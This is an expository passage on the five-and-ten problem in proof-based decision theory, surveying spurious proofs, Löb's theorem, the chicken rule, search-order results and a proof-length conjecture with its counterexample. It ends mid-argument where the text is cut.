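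The third design, from Demski and Garrabrant, has a default action:

```
define A():
    search for a long time for proofs of
        "A()=5 → U()=x  and  A()=10 → U()=y",   with x, y from {0, 5, 10}
    if one is found with x > y:  return 5
    else:                        return 10
```

This looks harmless, since no such proof should exist and the agent should fall back on the 10. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5. Let R be the ranking "A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=0". If R has a proof, the agent eventually finds a proof that favours the 5 and returns 5. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of R true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves □R → R, and by Löb's theorem it proves R. (Since the search is finite, a full argument needs the bounded version of the theorem.)

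Search order does not matter here. A proof that favours the 10 does not stop the search, and any proof that favours the 5 has the same effect as a proof of R. The marked steps of the nine-line derivation are therefore unnecessary.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because only the choice of default makes the agent prefer the 5. If the roles were exchanged, so that the agent took the 10 on finding a favourable proof and otherwise took the 5, the same argument would make it take the 10. Löb's theorem leads the agent to whichever action its program ties to finding a proof, whether that action is better or worse.

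*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the design to this core, using a choice between drinking coffee, worth 1, and a fatal act, worth −100. The agent follows the rule "if I can prove that I will do the fatal act, I do it; otherwise I drink coffee". By Löb's theorem, it does the fatal act. The fault is easy to see here because a proof that the agent will do something is not a reason to do it. The agent with a default in effect follows the same rule, because a proof that it takes the 5 can be extended to a proof of R, and a proof of R makes it take the 5.

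*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, traces the problem to the comparison of actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had described an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. This agent relies on a single conditional, whose premise is true because the agent takes the action. An agent that maximizes utility also relies on conditionals about actions it does not take, whose premises are false.

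Realistic agents can rarely prove that any action is optimal, but they can still have this problem. Fallenstein's example is the "meliorizer", an agent that takes a built-in fallback action unless it proves within a time limit that some other action is better. If the fallback is to take the 10 and the alternative is to take the 5, the meliorizer can prove that taking the 10 yields only 1, and so take the 5. It is designed much like the agent with a default, but for a practical reason.

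### A supplier of valid but misleading proofs

Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could be a problem for UDT, and Nesov and a forum member called orthonormal asked for a formal example. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a second program does the search and gives the agent a proof that some action is best, which the agent checks before acting on it.

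In Slepnev's first attempt, the agent program A took a proof P as input, and P had to be a proof about the value of A(P). This cannot work, because P would have to contain itself along with further text. He therefore added a program Q that generates the proof, so that the proof can refer to Q, which is short, instead of quoting itself:

```
define U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
    else:           return 10

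define A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
            A(Q())=a → U()=u   and   A(Q())≠a → U()≤u:
        return a
    else:
        decide by other means
```

Action 1 is now the worse action. The condition in A looks sensible because it requires a proof that action a yields u and that no other action yields more. Let X be the statement "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5", which ranks action 1 as the best. Q searches all possible proofs and returns the first proof of X it finds. X and Q refer to each other, which quining makes possible.

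Q may look like a program that runs forever, since the text of U gives no support to the second half of X. Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists:

1. Suppose that X is provable.
2. Q examines every proof, so it finds a proof of X and returns it.
3. A checks the proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
4. U returns 5, so the first half of X is true.
5. A(Q())≠1 is false, so the second half of X is true as well.

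Steps 2 to 5 follow from the source code of the three programs, and S can prove them. S therefore proves □X → X, and by the theorem it proves X. Q finds this proof and A returns 1, for a utility of 5. S has not proved anything false, because X is true once A has acted on it.

In the comments on Slepnev's post, Nesov says Q is dangerous because it accepts only a spurious argument and the agent acts on whatever Q finds. Q differs from an ordinary search, which would accept any suitable proof, only in ignoring natural proofs, such as the one that action 2 yields 10 and nothing yields more. Nesov calls this "motivated skepticism", and it is enough to make the preferred proof exist.

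Requiring a proof protects the agent from conditionals that are true but unprovable, but not from Q. The agent checks a proof of every statement it receives, yet the outcome still depends on how the supplier selects proofs. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent cannot rely on just any search procedure that returns only valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to choose arbitrary actions.

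As written, Q is also very slow, because it must go through all shorter strings before reaching the proof. Slepnev asked whether a program could construct the self-referential proof directly, perhaps by following the steps in the proof of Löb's theorem. He had tried this first and failed. A commenter called gRR sketched a possible construction, but nobody worked it out.

### Misleading proofs without a malicious supplier

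Slepnev warned that an agent's search procedure could behave like Q by accident. Suppose that the branch of U that returns 10 carries out a long computation first. The natural proof that action 2 is best must cover that computation, which makes the proof longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because it relies on the claim that the agent never enters that branch and can therefore ignore the computation. A designer might reasonably make the search begin with actions likely to have short proofs, and in this world such a search may reach the spurious proof first. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about searching short proofs first, noting that a world can be equivalent to the simple one but harder to predict, so that its shortest proof is spurious.

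A spurious proof doesn't always do harm. If the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the better action, and Slepnev notes that the agent may then choose correctly for a spurious reason. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a person knows that they will take a ten-dollar bill rather than a five. Asked what would happen if they took the five, the person might answer that they would have to be blind. The answer is absurd, but it concerns the worse action, and the person still takes the ten. A formal agent can instead know that it will take the five and have absurd expectations about the ten, which keep it from changing its choice.

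It is less clear whether an ordinary proof search can mislead an agent the way Q does. Orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world in which an agent that lists proofs by length, and acts on the first ranking it finds, would find a particular spurious ranking first. Slepnev replied that he didn't know.

gRR then tried to build such a world by letting U search for proofs as well. In one version, U looks for a proof of the spurious ranking and, if it finds one, returns 5 for action 1. Slepnev objected that S cannot simply read off "if the ranking is provable, it is true" from the programs, because A might find a different proof earlier and stop. A later version avoided this difficulty by making U return 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else as soon as it found the proof. The ranking is then provable, but gRR noticed that this no longer depends on the agent. U pays 5 for action 1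 and 0 for action 2 whichever agent it contains, so action 1 really is the best and the agent has made no mistake. In a further attempt, U used PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, and Slepnev questioned one of its first steps. None of these attempts settled orthonormal's question.

### Is the problem an artefact of the agent's design?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, argues that the derivation depends on an ambiguity. It challenges the step "if the ranking R is provable, the agent takes the 5" and considers two kinds of agent for which that step might hold.

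According to the post, the argument moves from "R is provable" to "this search finds a proof of R" without justification, and that step holds only for an oddly built agent. An agent that stops at the first proof ranking the two actions might reach a proof that the 10 is better before it reaches a proof of R. To establish the step, it would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier. The obvious way is to show that a provable statement never has a shorter disproof, but the agent cannot prove this. The step does hold for an agent that searches only for R and ignores every other proof, but that agent no longer looks for ways to maximize utility. Its programmer has told it to act on one arbitrary statement, and it will either take the 5 or run forever.

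The criticism of the first agent is correct but does not refute the formal derivation. Benson-Tilsen's asterisks mark the same gap, and he says the agent needs considerable information about its search order to close it. His agent with an oracle has that information. The post shows that an informal account is incomplete if it omits this condition, and that the problem does not affect every agent that searches for proofs.

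The criticism of the second agent fits Q well, since Q searches for a single statement, but it fits the agent with a default less well. That agent acts on any ranking that favours the 5, its search ends, and it takes the 10 if it finds nothing. It can also ignore contrary proofs without being perverse, because they support taking the 10, which it would do anyway. Fallenstein's meliorizer shows a practical reason for this design, since an agent that cannot find the optimal action may sensibly keep a fallback and look for improvements. The design is special, but a programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs could easily choose it.

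One reply to the post says that the core of the problem is not specific to any one algorithm. An agent that considers taking the 5 has to consider what its own reasoning would be like in a world where it does so, and the five-and-ten problem tests how an algorithm handles this. The reply grants that a breakdown is "not at all inevitable". Often nobody can run the test without first changing the algorithm, which means deliberately breaking it to learn something. The post's author answered that this more general question about counterfactuals was separate, and that the objection concerned only the step that uses Löb's theorem. The author is right that the reply does not defend that step. The reply does establish the more modest point that even if a given agent is safe from the derivation, its designer still has to explain how it evaluates an action that it will not take.

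Another comment under the post objects to an informal version of the problem, which also appears in *5-and-10*. In that version, the agent reasons that it is a money-optimizer, so if it takes the 5, the 5 must be more money than the 10. According to the comment, "I know that I'm a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, which the agent's own choices can disprove. This is a good answer to the informal version, but the formal derivation contains no such claim. It uses only the agent's source code, from which S proves how the agent responds to particular proofs.

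Commenters on *Pitfalls with proofs* raise another objection to the use of Löb's theorem. The post describes a robot that takes an action whenever it finds a proof that it will, so such a proof can make it take the $5. One commenter argues that the robot would have to prove its own consistency, and that a system which can generally prove □P → P is inconsistent. A system that proves □P → P for every P is indeed inconsistent, but the argument needs it for only one statement, and S can prove that case from the robot's program without assuming that S is consistent. The objection is stronger against an agent that stops at the first ranking it finds, because predicting its choice may require proving that no rival proof comes earlier.

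Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem can remain even if no real agent is certain of its own action, since its hardware can fail. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual difficulty within that 95%. Uncertainty can also make the consequences of an unlikely action well defined but still unreasonable. They imagine an agent that almost always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it has made a mistake.

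A commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, which would remove the false premises. Slepnev replied with Newcomb's problem, where the world contains two runs of the agent. If both runs use the same random variable, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each run has its own variable, the agent can learn nothing about one run from a random change in the other, and it still has to deduce how the two are connected.

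*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem in agents based on logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. It describes spurious conditionals in proof-based systems as another form of this problem. One attempted fix for logical inductor agents is to take every action with some small probability. The post gives the chicken rule as the equivalent for agents that search for proofs. Under this rule, an agent immediately takes any action that S proves it does not take.

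## What happens if the agent takes any action it can prove it will not take?

Nesov worked out the chicken rule in April 2011, while looking for conditions under which an agent finds the right conditionals. His original wording, which he gives in a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The agent plays against its own proof system, S. If it takes an action that S has proved it will not take, it makes that theorem false.

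Slepnev's post, from December 2011, builds the rule into an agent that has no limit on proof length:

```
define A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() is not a":  return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that S proves "A()=a → U()=u"
        if there is no such u:  give up
    return the action with the largest u
```

Slepnev wanted to remove the limit L because it is a "magic constant" that nothing in U determines. But without a limit, an ordinary program would search forever if no proof existed. He therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imagined device that correctly reports whether a given ordinary program halts. To find out whether S proves a statement, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches through all proofs in S and halts if it finds one of that statement.

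One reader objected that a halting oracle cannot answer questions about programs that call the oracle, as A and U do. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about the search program, which just checks proofs and never calls the oracle. S still needs some assumption about the oracle to prove anything about A and U. For Newcomb's problem, it seems enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but S can also contain a full description of the oracle, which several of the arguments below require.

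### The two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's proof that the agent takes only the uncertain box has two parts.

*Lemma 1.* S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000. Both follow from the text of U, whatever program A is.

*Lemma 2.* S proves no other utility for either action. If S proved a second utility for an action, it could prove that the agent does not take that action. The agent would then take it in the first loop, so S would be unsound.

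The agent therefore passes through the first loop without stopping, finds exactly 1,000,000 and 1,000 in the second, and returns 1. The chicken rule never fires, but the proof of Lemma 2 depends on what the agent would do if the rule fired.

In the comments, Slepnev and a reader worked out how much one has to assume about S. For the action that A checks first, consistency is enough:

1. Suppose that S proves that A() is not a, where a is the action A checks first.
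2. Whatever S proves, it also proves to be provable. So S proves that this refutation exists.
3. The source code of A shows that A returns a whenever such a refutation exists. So S proves A()=a.
4. S has now proved both A()=a and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

The argument is harder for the next action on the list, b. A returns b only if S refutes b and does not refute a. S cannot prove that it does not refute a, since an inconsistent system refutes everything. Adding the axiom that S is consistent gives a larger theory that can prove it. If S refuted b, the larger theory would be inconsistent. Soundness rules this out too, because a sound system is consistent, and adding a true axiom to a sound system cannot produce a contradiction.

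One commenter suggested dropping the first loop, which takes refuted actions, and choosing the action with the highest utility among those that S does not refute. Nesov replied that such an agent might never consider all its actions. If S proved that the agent takes action 1, S would also refute the others, and the agent would take action 1 even if another action had higher utility. In his view, this agent uses the laws of nature to predict what it will do instead of working out what it should do.

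### What the agent guarantees

The proof of Lemma 2 uses nothing specific to Newcomb's problem, so in any world a sound S proves at most one utility for each action of this agent. This implies Slepnev's optimality claim that the agent always takes the action S proves to be the best, if there is one. S proves an action to be the best if it proves an exact utility for every action and the utility for this action is the highest. When the agent takes such an action, it receives that utility. Slepnev adds, without writing out the details, that his proof for Newcomb's problem carries over easily to other simple problems such as the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

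In the five-and-ten problem, S proves that taking the 10 yields 10, so it cannot also prove that taking the 10 yields 0. The nine-line derivation fails at the step from "A()=5 is provable" to A()=5, because a proof that the agent takes the 5 would also prove that it does not take the 10, and the agent would then take the 10. The agent can find only one utility for each action, so the order in which it looks for them no longer matters.

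The claim covers only worlds where every action has a provable utility. If a single action lacks one, the agent gives up, even when S proves an excellent result for another. Slepnev admitted that it is easy to write a world program that makes the agent give up. He hoped that the worlds in which it does not give up would roughly match the informal class of "fair" problems, in which the utility depends only on the action taken, but he had no strong argument for this. A reader asked about worlds where longer computation lowers the utility, for example because a medical discovery saves more lives if it comes sooner. Slepnev knew of no convincing theory for them.

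The two classes do not match. In the following world, the agent finds a utility for each action and still chooses badly:

```
define U():
    if A() = 5:  return 5
    if S proves "A() is not 10":  return 0
    return 10
```

A sound S does not refute A()=10, because the agent would respond by taking the 10. The last line of U therefore seems to describe what taking the 10 would bring, and a program that always returns 10 does get 10. The agent with the chicken rule takes the 5. To see why, let K be the statement "if A()=10, then S proves that A() is not 10":

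1. Suppose that K is provable. Then S proves A()=10 → U()=0, because U returns 0 in exactly that case. S also proves A()=5 → U()=5.
2. Suppose further that A()=10. The agent may have returned 10 in its first loop. In that case S refutes A()=10, so K holds.
3. Otherwise the agent compared utilities and preferred the 10. It must have found some utility other than 0 for the 10, or other than 5 for the 5. But two different utilities for an action refute that action, so the agent would have stopped in its first loop. This case is impossible.
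4. So if K is provable, K is true. S can follow these steps, and by Löb's theorem it proves K.

S then proves that taking the 10 yields 0, so the agent prefers 5. The same oddity occurs in Newcomb's problem, where S proves that the agent would take both boxes only if it had a proof that it would not take them. It does no harm there, because U depends only on the action, not on the reason for it.

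### A finite version of the rule

The agent needs an oracle because the first loop covers proofs of every length. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes a version that an ordinary program can run. Nesov compares the chicken rule to the usual proof that no program can decide whether any given program halts, in which a program asks the supposed decider about itself and then does the opposite. An agent can also use this "diagonal step" against a real predictor if it knows how the predictor works and has time to simulate it. In the chicken rule, the predictor is the agent's own proof system.

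An agent without an oracle can't stay unpredictable forever, because a full trace of its run proves which action it took. A proof that comes after the decision does no harm, so the agent only has to stay unpredictable to S until it decides. To ensure this, its designer needs to know how soon it will decide.

In Newcomb's problem, the designer can write out proofs of the two correct conditionals in advance. If S generates proofs in order of length, it produces both within some number of steps, N. Before choosing, the agent runs S for N steps and acts against any prediction of its own action that appears. If S is sound, no such prediction appears in those steps.

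This does not yet exclude a spurious conditional such as A()=1 → U()=0, whose proof may also be no longer than k. Together with the correct conditional for action 1, it refutes A()=1, but the combined proof is a little longer than 2k and may not appear within N steps. Nesov therefore extends the check to M steps, enough to cover the combined proof. If a spurious conditional appeared within the first N steps, a refutation would then appear within M steps, the agent would take the refuted action, and S would be unsound. The agent therefore finds only the correct utilities, as it would with an oracle, but this method requires someone to know k.

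A commenter pointed out a possible circularity. The number of steps is part of the agent's source code, so raising it could make proofs about the agent longer and increase k. This cannot happen in Newcomb's problem, because the two proofs do not use the agent's code, but Nesov conceded that it could happen elsewhere. The designer would then need a k that is still large enough after M is built into the agent.

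The rule blocks unconditional predictions such as "A()=1", but conditional ones can remain provable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent may still prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", which is the kind of statement it needs. In the comments, Nesov suggests that this may be a good account of control in general. An agent controls an event if one can predict the event only by assuming what the agent does.

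### Rosser's trick and the length of refutations

In 2023 another LessWrong contributor rediscovered the rule through a technique that the logician J. Barkley Rosser used in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's theorem. Rosser replaced Gödel's sentence, which asserts that it has no proof, with one asserting that for any proof of it there is a proof of its negation of the same length or shorter. The rediscovered agent compares proof lengths in a similar way. It considers the actions one at a time, searching all proofs in PA from shortest to longest. If it finds a proof that it will not take the action, it takes that action immediately. If it finds a proof that taking the action implies a particular utility, it records the utility, finishes checking proofs of that length and moves on to the next action. At the end it takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

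This agent needs neither an oracle nor a number chosen in advance, though it will search forever if some action has no provable utility. Let n be the length of the shortest proof that gives action a some utility. If PA is consistent, every refutation of a, meaning a proof that the agent does not take a, is longer than n. The agent examines all proofs up to length n, so a refutation among them would make it return a. Because the run uses no oracle and halts, PA would prove that the agent returns a, contradicting the refutation. Consistency is therefore enough for this result to hold for every action on the list.

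A proof that first derives "A() is not a" and then concludes that a yields 0 contains a complete refutation of a. The agent would have to find that refutation before reaching the conclusion, so it can never adopt such a conditional. But a proof can also assume A()=a, derive a contradiction and conclude U()=0 without stating the refutation as a separate line. The post acknowledges that the same conclusion can be proved in different ways, and proposes looking for refutations in proofs somewhat longer than n, for example up to length n + 100. No fixed margin is certain to be enough, because refuting the action may require combining the spurious proof with the correct one, and the agent doesn't know how long the correct one is. Nesov's version assumes the agent knows this length, and gets a stronger guarantee.

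### Contradictions that do not mention the action

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* uses a similar detour to object to the rule. In its example, an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. From scans of its brain, the agent can prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the 5. It can also prove that if it takes the 10, it will first picture a 10. The premise that it takes the 10 therefore implies that it pictures both numbers, which is a contradiction, so it can prove any utility for taking the 10. The same argument works with a reliable predictor in place of the mental picture. The post argues that the chicken rule gives no protection, because the agent proves facts only about what accompanies its action, never about the action itself.

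This objection fails against the agent with an oracle. If S proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that taking the 10 would require picturing a 10, then S also proves that the agent does not take the 10. The oracle would report that such a proof exists, so the agent would take the 10 and S would be unsound. A sound S therefore cannot prove that the agent pictures only a 5. The objection is stronger against versions with limited searches, which may find the spurious conditional before the refutation. The post also calls the rule "a hack" because it avoids one kind of contradiction without defining what a counterfactual is. The world that pays 0 when S refutes the 10 supports this complaint, since the agent there has a unique utility for each action, but one of those utilities is misleading.

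### When the proof system is unsound

If S mistakenly proves that the agent will not do something terrible, the agent does it without considering the consequences. This can happen even if S is consistent. Let S be PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The axiom is false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not lead to a contradiction. S proves that S is inconsistent, and hence that S refutes every action. S therefore proves that the agent takes the first action it checks. Suppose the agent checks drinking coffee first and a fatal act second. S proves that the agent drinks the coffee, and therefore that it does not do the fatal act. When the agent runs, the oracle correctly reports that S does not refute drinking coffee but does refute the fatal act, so the agent does the fatal act.

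Slepnev requires all the axioms of S to be true statements about the universe, and a theory about a real environment would include many that are less certain than those of PA. One reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* thought that assuming the soundness of PA adds little to a model that already requires an impossible oracle, which seems right as far as arithmetic goes. A false axiom can make even an ordinary proof-searching agent choose badly. With the chicken rule, a single false theorem that the agent will not take some action can also make it take that action, regardless of the utilities it would have found.

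### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

The definition of the oracle agent doesn't specify which action the first loop checks first. A 2013 forum discussion showed that this order matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the loop never stops early when S is sound. Suppose A and B are oracle agents that use the same S, but A checks "defect" first and B checks "cooperate" first. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

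Let T be S with the added axiom that S is inconsistent. T proves that every refutation exists, so it also proves that both agents stop at their first check, where A defects and gets 3 while B cooperates and gets 0. T is consistent and proves everything that S proves. S therefore cannot prove that A gets 1 for defecting, or T would prove that A gets both 1 and 3. The only utility that S could prove for A's defection is 3, and the only one it could prove for B's cooperation is 0.

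A cannot find a utility for both actions. If it did, it would find 3 for defecting, the highest payoff in the game, so it would defect and get 3. This would require B to cooperate. But B could at best prove that cooperating yields 0, while defecting always yields at least 1, so B would not cooperate. A therefore gives up. Two agents with the same order would have cooperated.

Slepnev's claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma covers only identical agents, so this case doesn't contradict it, but it shows that the result can fail when the agents differ even slightly. One proposed repair was to drop the separate checks and go through all theorems of S in a single list, taking an action as soon as its refutation appears. This helps if S can prove that the two agents' lists would lead them to the same choice. If the lists differ and S cannot prove this, T again has the agents acting differently and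 the problem returns.

### Self-knowledge and self-modification

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. This is accurate, since the rule works by preventing S from proving what the agent will choose. Slepnev presents the same fact as an advantage. The world is still deterministic, but S cannot derive which action the agent will take, so each action can be treated as open. The loss is also limited, because a stronger theory can still prove which action the agent takes, and in the finite version S itself can prove it after the decision.

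Benson-Tilsen also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule. If S is sound, the rule never fires, and an agent that trusted S might see it as a useless line that slows the program down. But S cannot prove that the line is useless, because proving that S never refutes an action would prove that S is consistent. Deleting the line would also change which statements about the agent are provable, and the protection depends on those statements. Whether the agent would keep the rule remains an open question. The explicit line may not be essential, since a version of the agent in provability logic works without a separate rule. Extending the rule to agents that reason with probabilities is less straightforward, because an action can have probability zero without the agent having refuted it.

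Benson-Tilsen proves that if an agent knows the order of its own search, only a search order with the same effect as the chicken rule guarantees the best result. He therefore concludes that the sabotage may be unavoidable for such agents.

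## Can the order or the length of proofs separate real consequences from spurious ones?

An agent that keeps the first utility it can prove for each action takes the 10 under some search orders and the 5 under others. Benson-Tilsen worked out which orders lead to which action, using his oracle agent. This agent goes down a fixed list of possible utilities for each action, and if several actions tie for the highest recorded utility, it takes the highest-numbered action.

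S can derive the order of each list from the agent's source code. The analysis assumes that S is sound and that the world is behavioural (the utility depends only on the action) and transparent (S proves the correct conditional for every action).

### Only two utilities matter for each action

Let u(a) be the utility that action a really yields, and f(a) the first utility on a's list. The agent always records one of these two, however long the list is:

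1. The world is transparent, so S proves A()=a → U()=u(a). The agent therefore stops at u(a) or earlier.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, at some other utility v. S then proves that action a yields v and also that it yields u(a), so S refutes A()=a.
3. A refuted premise implies anything, so S proves every conditional about a, including the one for f(a).
4. Since f(a) is first on the list, the agent records f(a).

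The order of the list after its first entry therefore does not affect the choice. S can also carry out this argument itself, which the next proof requires.

### Domination and safety

One utility *beats* another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. The agent takes the action whose recorded utility beats all the others. One action is better than another if its real utility beats the other's.

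Benson-Tilsen says that action b *dominates* action a if u(b) and f(b) are both greater than f(a). If S refuted a, the agent would record f(a) as the utility of a. It would record either u(b) or f(b) for b, and both are higher, so it would not take a, which would make the refutation true.

An action is *safe* if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. The theorem is that the agent always takes the one safe action. To prove it, let c be the action the agent takes. S is sound, so the agent has recorded the real utility u(c).

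If a worse action b dominated c, S would prove something false. In that case, if S refuted A()=c, the agent would record f(c), and the utility it recorded for b would exceed f(c), so it would not take c. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves "if S refutes A()=c, then A() is not c". By Löb's theorem, S then refutes A()=c, but the agent does take c.

Now suppose that c fails to dominate some better action b. Since u(b) beats u(c) and the agent passed over b, it must have recorded f(b) rather than u(b), and u(c) must beat f(b). Since c does not dominate b, f(c) cannot also beat f(b), so f(b) beats f(c). S can prove that the agent records f(b), because S proves that each of its theorems is provable. If S refuted c, the agent would record f(c) and prefer b. By Löb's theorem, S again refutes the action that the agent takes, which is impossible.

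This shows that c is the only safe action. Every better action is unsafe because c dominates it despite being worse, and every action worse than c is unsafe because it fails to dominate c.

With this theorem, someone who knows the real utilities and the first entry on each list can easily predict what the agent will do. They go through the actions once, comparing each with the current winner. If one action dominates the other, it wins, and if neither dominates, the better one wins. Benson-Tilsen shows that this relation is transitive, so the final winner is the action the agent takes.

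### The five-and-ten problem under four search orders

In the five-and-ten problem, let the action of taking the 10 have the higher number, so that it wins ties. The theorem then gives these results:

| First value tested for the 5 | First value tested for the 10 | Recorded for the 5 | Recorded for the 10 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 (spurious) | the 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (spurious) | 10 | the 10 |
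| 10 | 10 | 10 (spurious) | 10 | the 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 5 | 10 | the 10 |

In the first row, the real utility of taking the 5 and the first value the agent tests for it are both 5. Both are greater than 0, the first value the agent tests for taking the 10. The worse action therefore dominates the better one, and the agent takes the 5.

Testing 0 first for both actions reverses the domination, but only because ties go to the 10. If S refuted taking the 5, the agent would record 0 for that action and either 0 or 10 for taking the 10, and it would take the 10 in both cases. By Löb's theorem, S does refute taking the 5, so the agent makes the right choice but records a spurious 0 for the 5. If ties went to the 5 instead, the same test order would lead the agent to take the 5, so the result depends on a tie rule that has nothing to do with the money.

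When 10 is the highest possible utility and comes first on both lists, the agent takes the 10 under either tie rule. Under the rule used here, S still refutes taking the 5, and the agent records a spurious utility of 10 for that action. This does no harm, because taking the 10 has a real utility of 10 and wins the tie.

The last row uses 11, a value that U never returns. S can prove A()=a → U()=11 only by refuting A()=a. If S refuted either action, the agent would record 11 for it and then take an action that S had refuted. A sound S therefore refutes neither action, and the agent records the correct utilities, 5 and 10.

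### Why the highest value has to come first

Benson-Tilsen's general version of the last row puts ∞, a symbol that counts as greater than any number, first on every list. No real utility beats ∞, so no action dominates another, and the best action is the safe one. The test for ∞ works like the chicken rule. It checks whether S refutes the action, and if so, that action ranks ahead of every action that S has not refuted, so the program needs no separate instruction to take refuted actions.

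His corollary is that no other kind of list guarantees the best result to a designer who knows which actions and utilities are possible but not which utility goes with which action. The first value tested for each action must be at least as high as every possible utility. The proof constructs a world in which any other choice fails:

1. Let a be the action whose first-tested value is lowest, with any tie going to the lower-numbered action. Suppose that some possible utility y is higher than f(a).
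2. Let b be another action, in a world where b yields y.
3. Both f(b) and u(b) beat f(a), so b dominates a.
4. The agent therefore does not take a, even if a yields far more than y.

So f(a) is at least as high as every possible utility. Since a has the lowest first-tested value, the same holds for the other actions.

Step 4 works only if some possible utility is above y. If y is the highest, the agent loses nothing by passing over a, so the corollary has a small exception. For example, suppose there are two actions and the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10. A designer can test 5 first for the action that wins ties and 10 first for the other, and the agent will still always get the best available result. The exception disappears when utilities have no upper limit. Benson-Tilsen seems to have this case in mind, since he lets the real utility of a be "arbitrarily large".

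MIRI's summary of the report limits the result to "this class of simple agents", but the reason behind it is more general. Suppose that an agent would not take action a if S refuted it, meaning that S proved the agent does not take a. If S can establish this from the source code, it proves that a refutation of a would be correct. By Löb's theorem, S then refutes a, and the agent does not take it even in a world where a has the highest payoff. A rule that the agent takes a if S refutes it protects a from this, and testing the highest value first is one way to write that rule into the program.

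Order therefore separates real consequences from spurious ones in this model, but only by preventing S from refuting the actions. Probabilities do not easily solve the problem. The closest probabilistic equivalent is an agent that immediately takes any action with probability 0. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this rule may only force the action to have an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Benson-Tilsen's evidence that self-knowledge must be limited covers only agents that have all the logical consequences of their beliefs available. He suggests a theory of reasoning for agents that have not yet derived everything their beliefs imply.

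### Comparing the lengths of proofs

An oracle reports only whether a proof exists, but someone who can examine the proofs can also compare their lengths. In the simple five-and-ten problem, "A()=10 → U()=10" takes a few lines to prove from the text of U, while "A()=10 → U()=0" needs a longer argument about the agent. Proof length might therefore indicate which conditional describes the world.

Scott Garrabrant turned this idea into a conjecture at a MIRI workshop on decision theory. He proposed that if the shortest proof of P → Q is much shorter than the shortest proof of P → not Q, then Q is a "legitimate counterfactual consequence" of P. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the empty box is such a consequence of taking both boxes, whether or not the person actually takes both.

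The conjecture is deliberately informal. No accepted definition of a legitimate consequence exists, and finding one would solve several open problems in decision theory. Garrabrant suggested that "much shorter" could provisionally mean half as long. He left the proof system unspecified so that no one could refute the conjecture with a statement that is hard to prove in PA but has a short, obvious proof in a stronger system. The test is only a sufficient condition, so a consequence can fail it and still be legitimate. The conjecture looked false to most people at the workshop, who nicknamed it the "trolljecture", but they tried and failed to find a good counterexample.

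The test amounts to checking that P → Q has a short proof and that P has no comparably short refutation. A refutation of P can be turned into a proof of P → not Q with only a few more steps. Conversely, proofs of P → Q and P → not Q together refute P. So if P → Q has a short proof, the shortest refutation of P is about as long as the shortest proof of P → not Q.

This makes the test stricter than an agent that searches short proofs first. Slepnev's world with a long computation can mislead such an agent, because the shorter proof may be a spurious one that refutes the better action. But the same refutation also proves the opposite of the spurious conditional with little extra length. The spurious proof is therefore not much shorter than the proof of its opposite, and the test gives the spurious conditional no support. A counterexample to the conjecture needs a false consequence whose proof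 does not refute the action.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat constructed such a case in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It uses the following programs, both of which need an oracle for their tests:

```
define U():
    if A() = 2:           return 5
    if PA is consistent:  return 10
    return 0

define A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10":  return 1
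    else:                           return 2
```

The agent looks sensible. Action 2 yields 5, so the only open question is whether action 1 yields 10. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves this, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so a program that always returned 1 would get 10.

PA nevertheless proves A()=1 → U()=0. This conditional excludes exactly one case, "A()=1 and U() is not 0". Let T be PA with that case added as an axiom. In T, one can argue as follows:

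1. If PA were inconsistent, action 1 would yield 0. But A()=1 and U() is not 0, so PA is consistent.
2. Since A()=1, the agent's search succeeded. PA therefore proves A()=1 → U()=10.
3. PA can prove that this search succeeded, so it also proves A()=1. It follows that PA proves U()=10.
4. If PA also proved A()=1 → U()=0, it would prove that U() is both 10 and 0. PA is consistent, so it does not prove this conditional.
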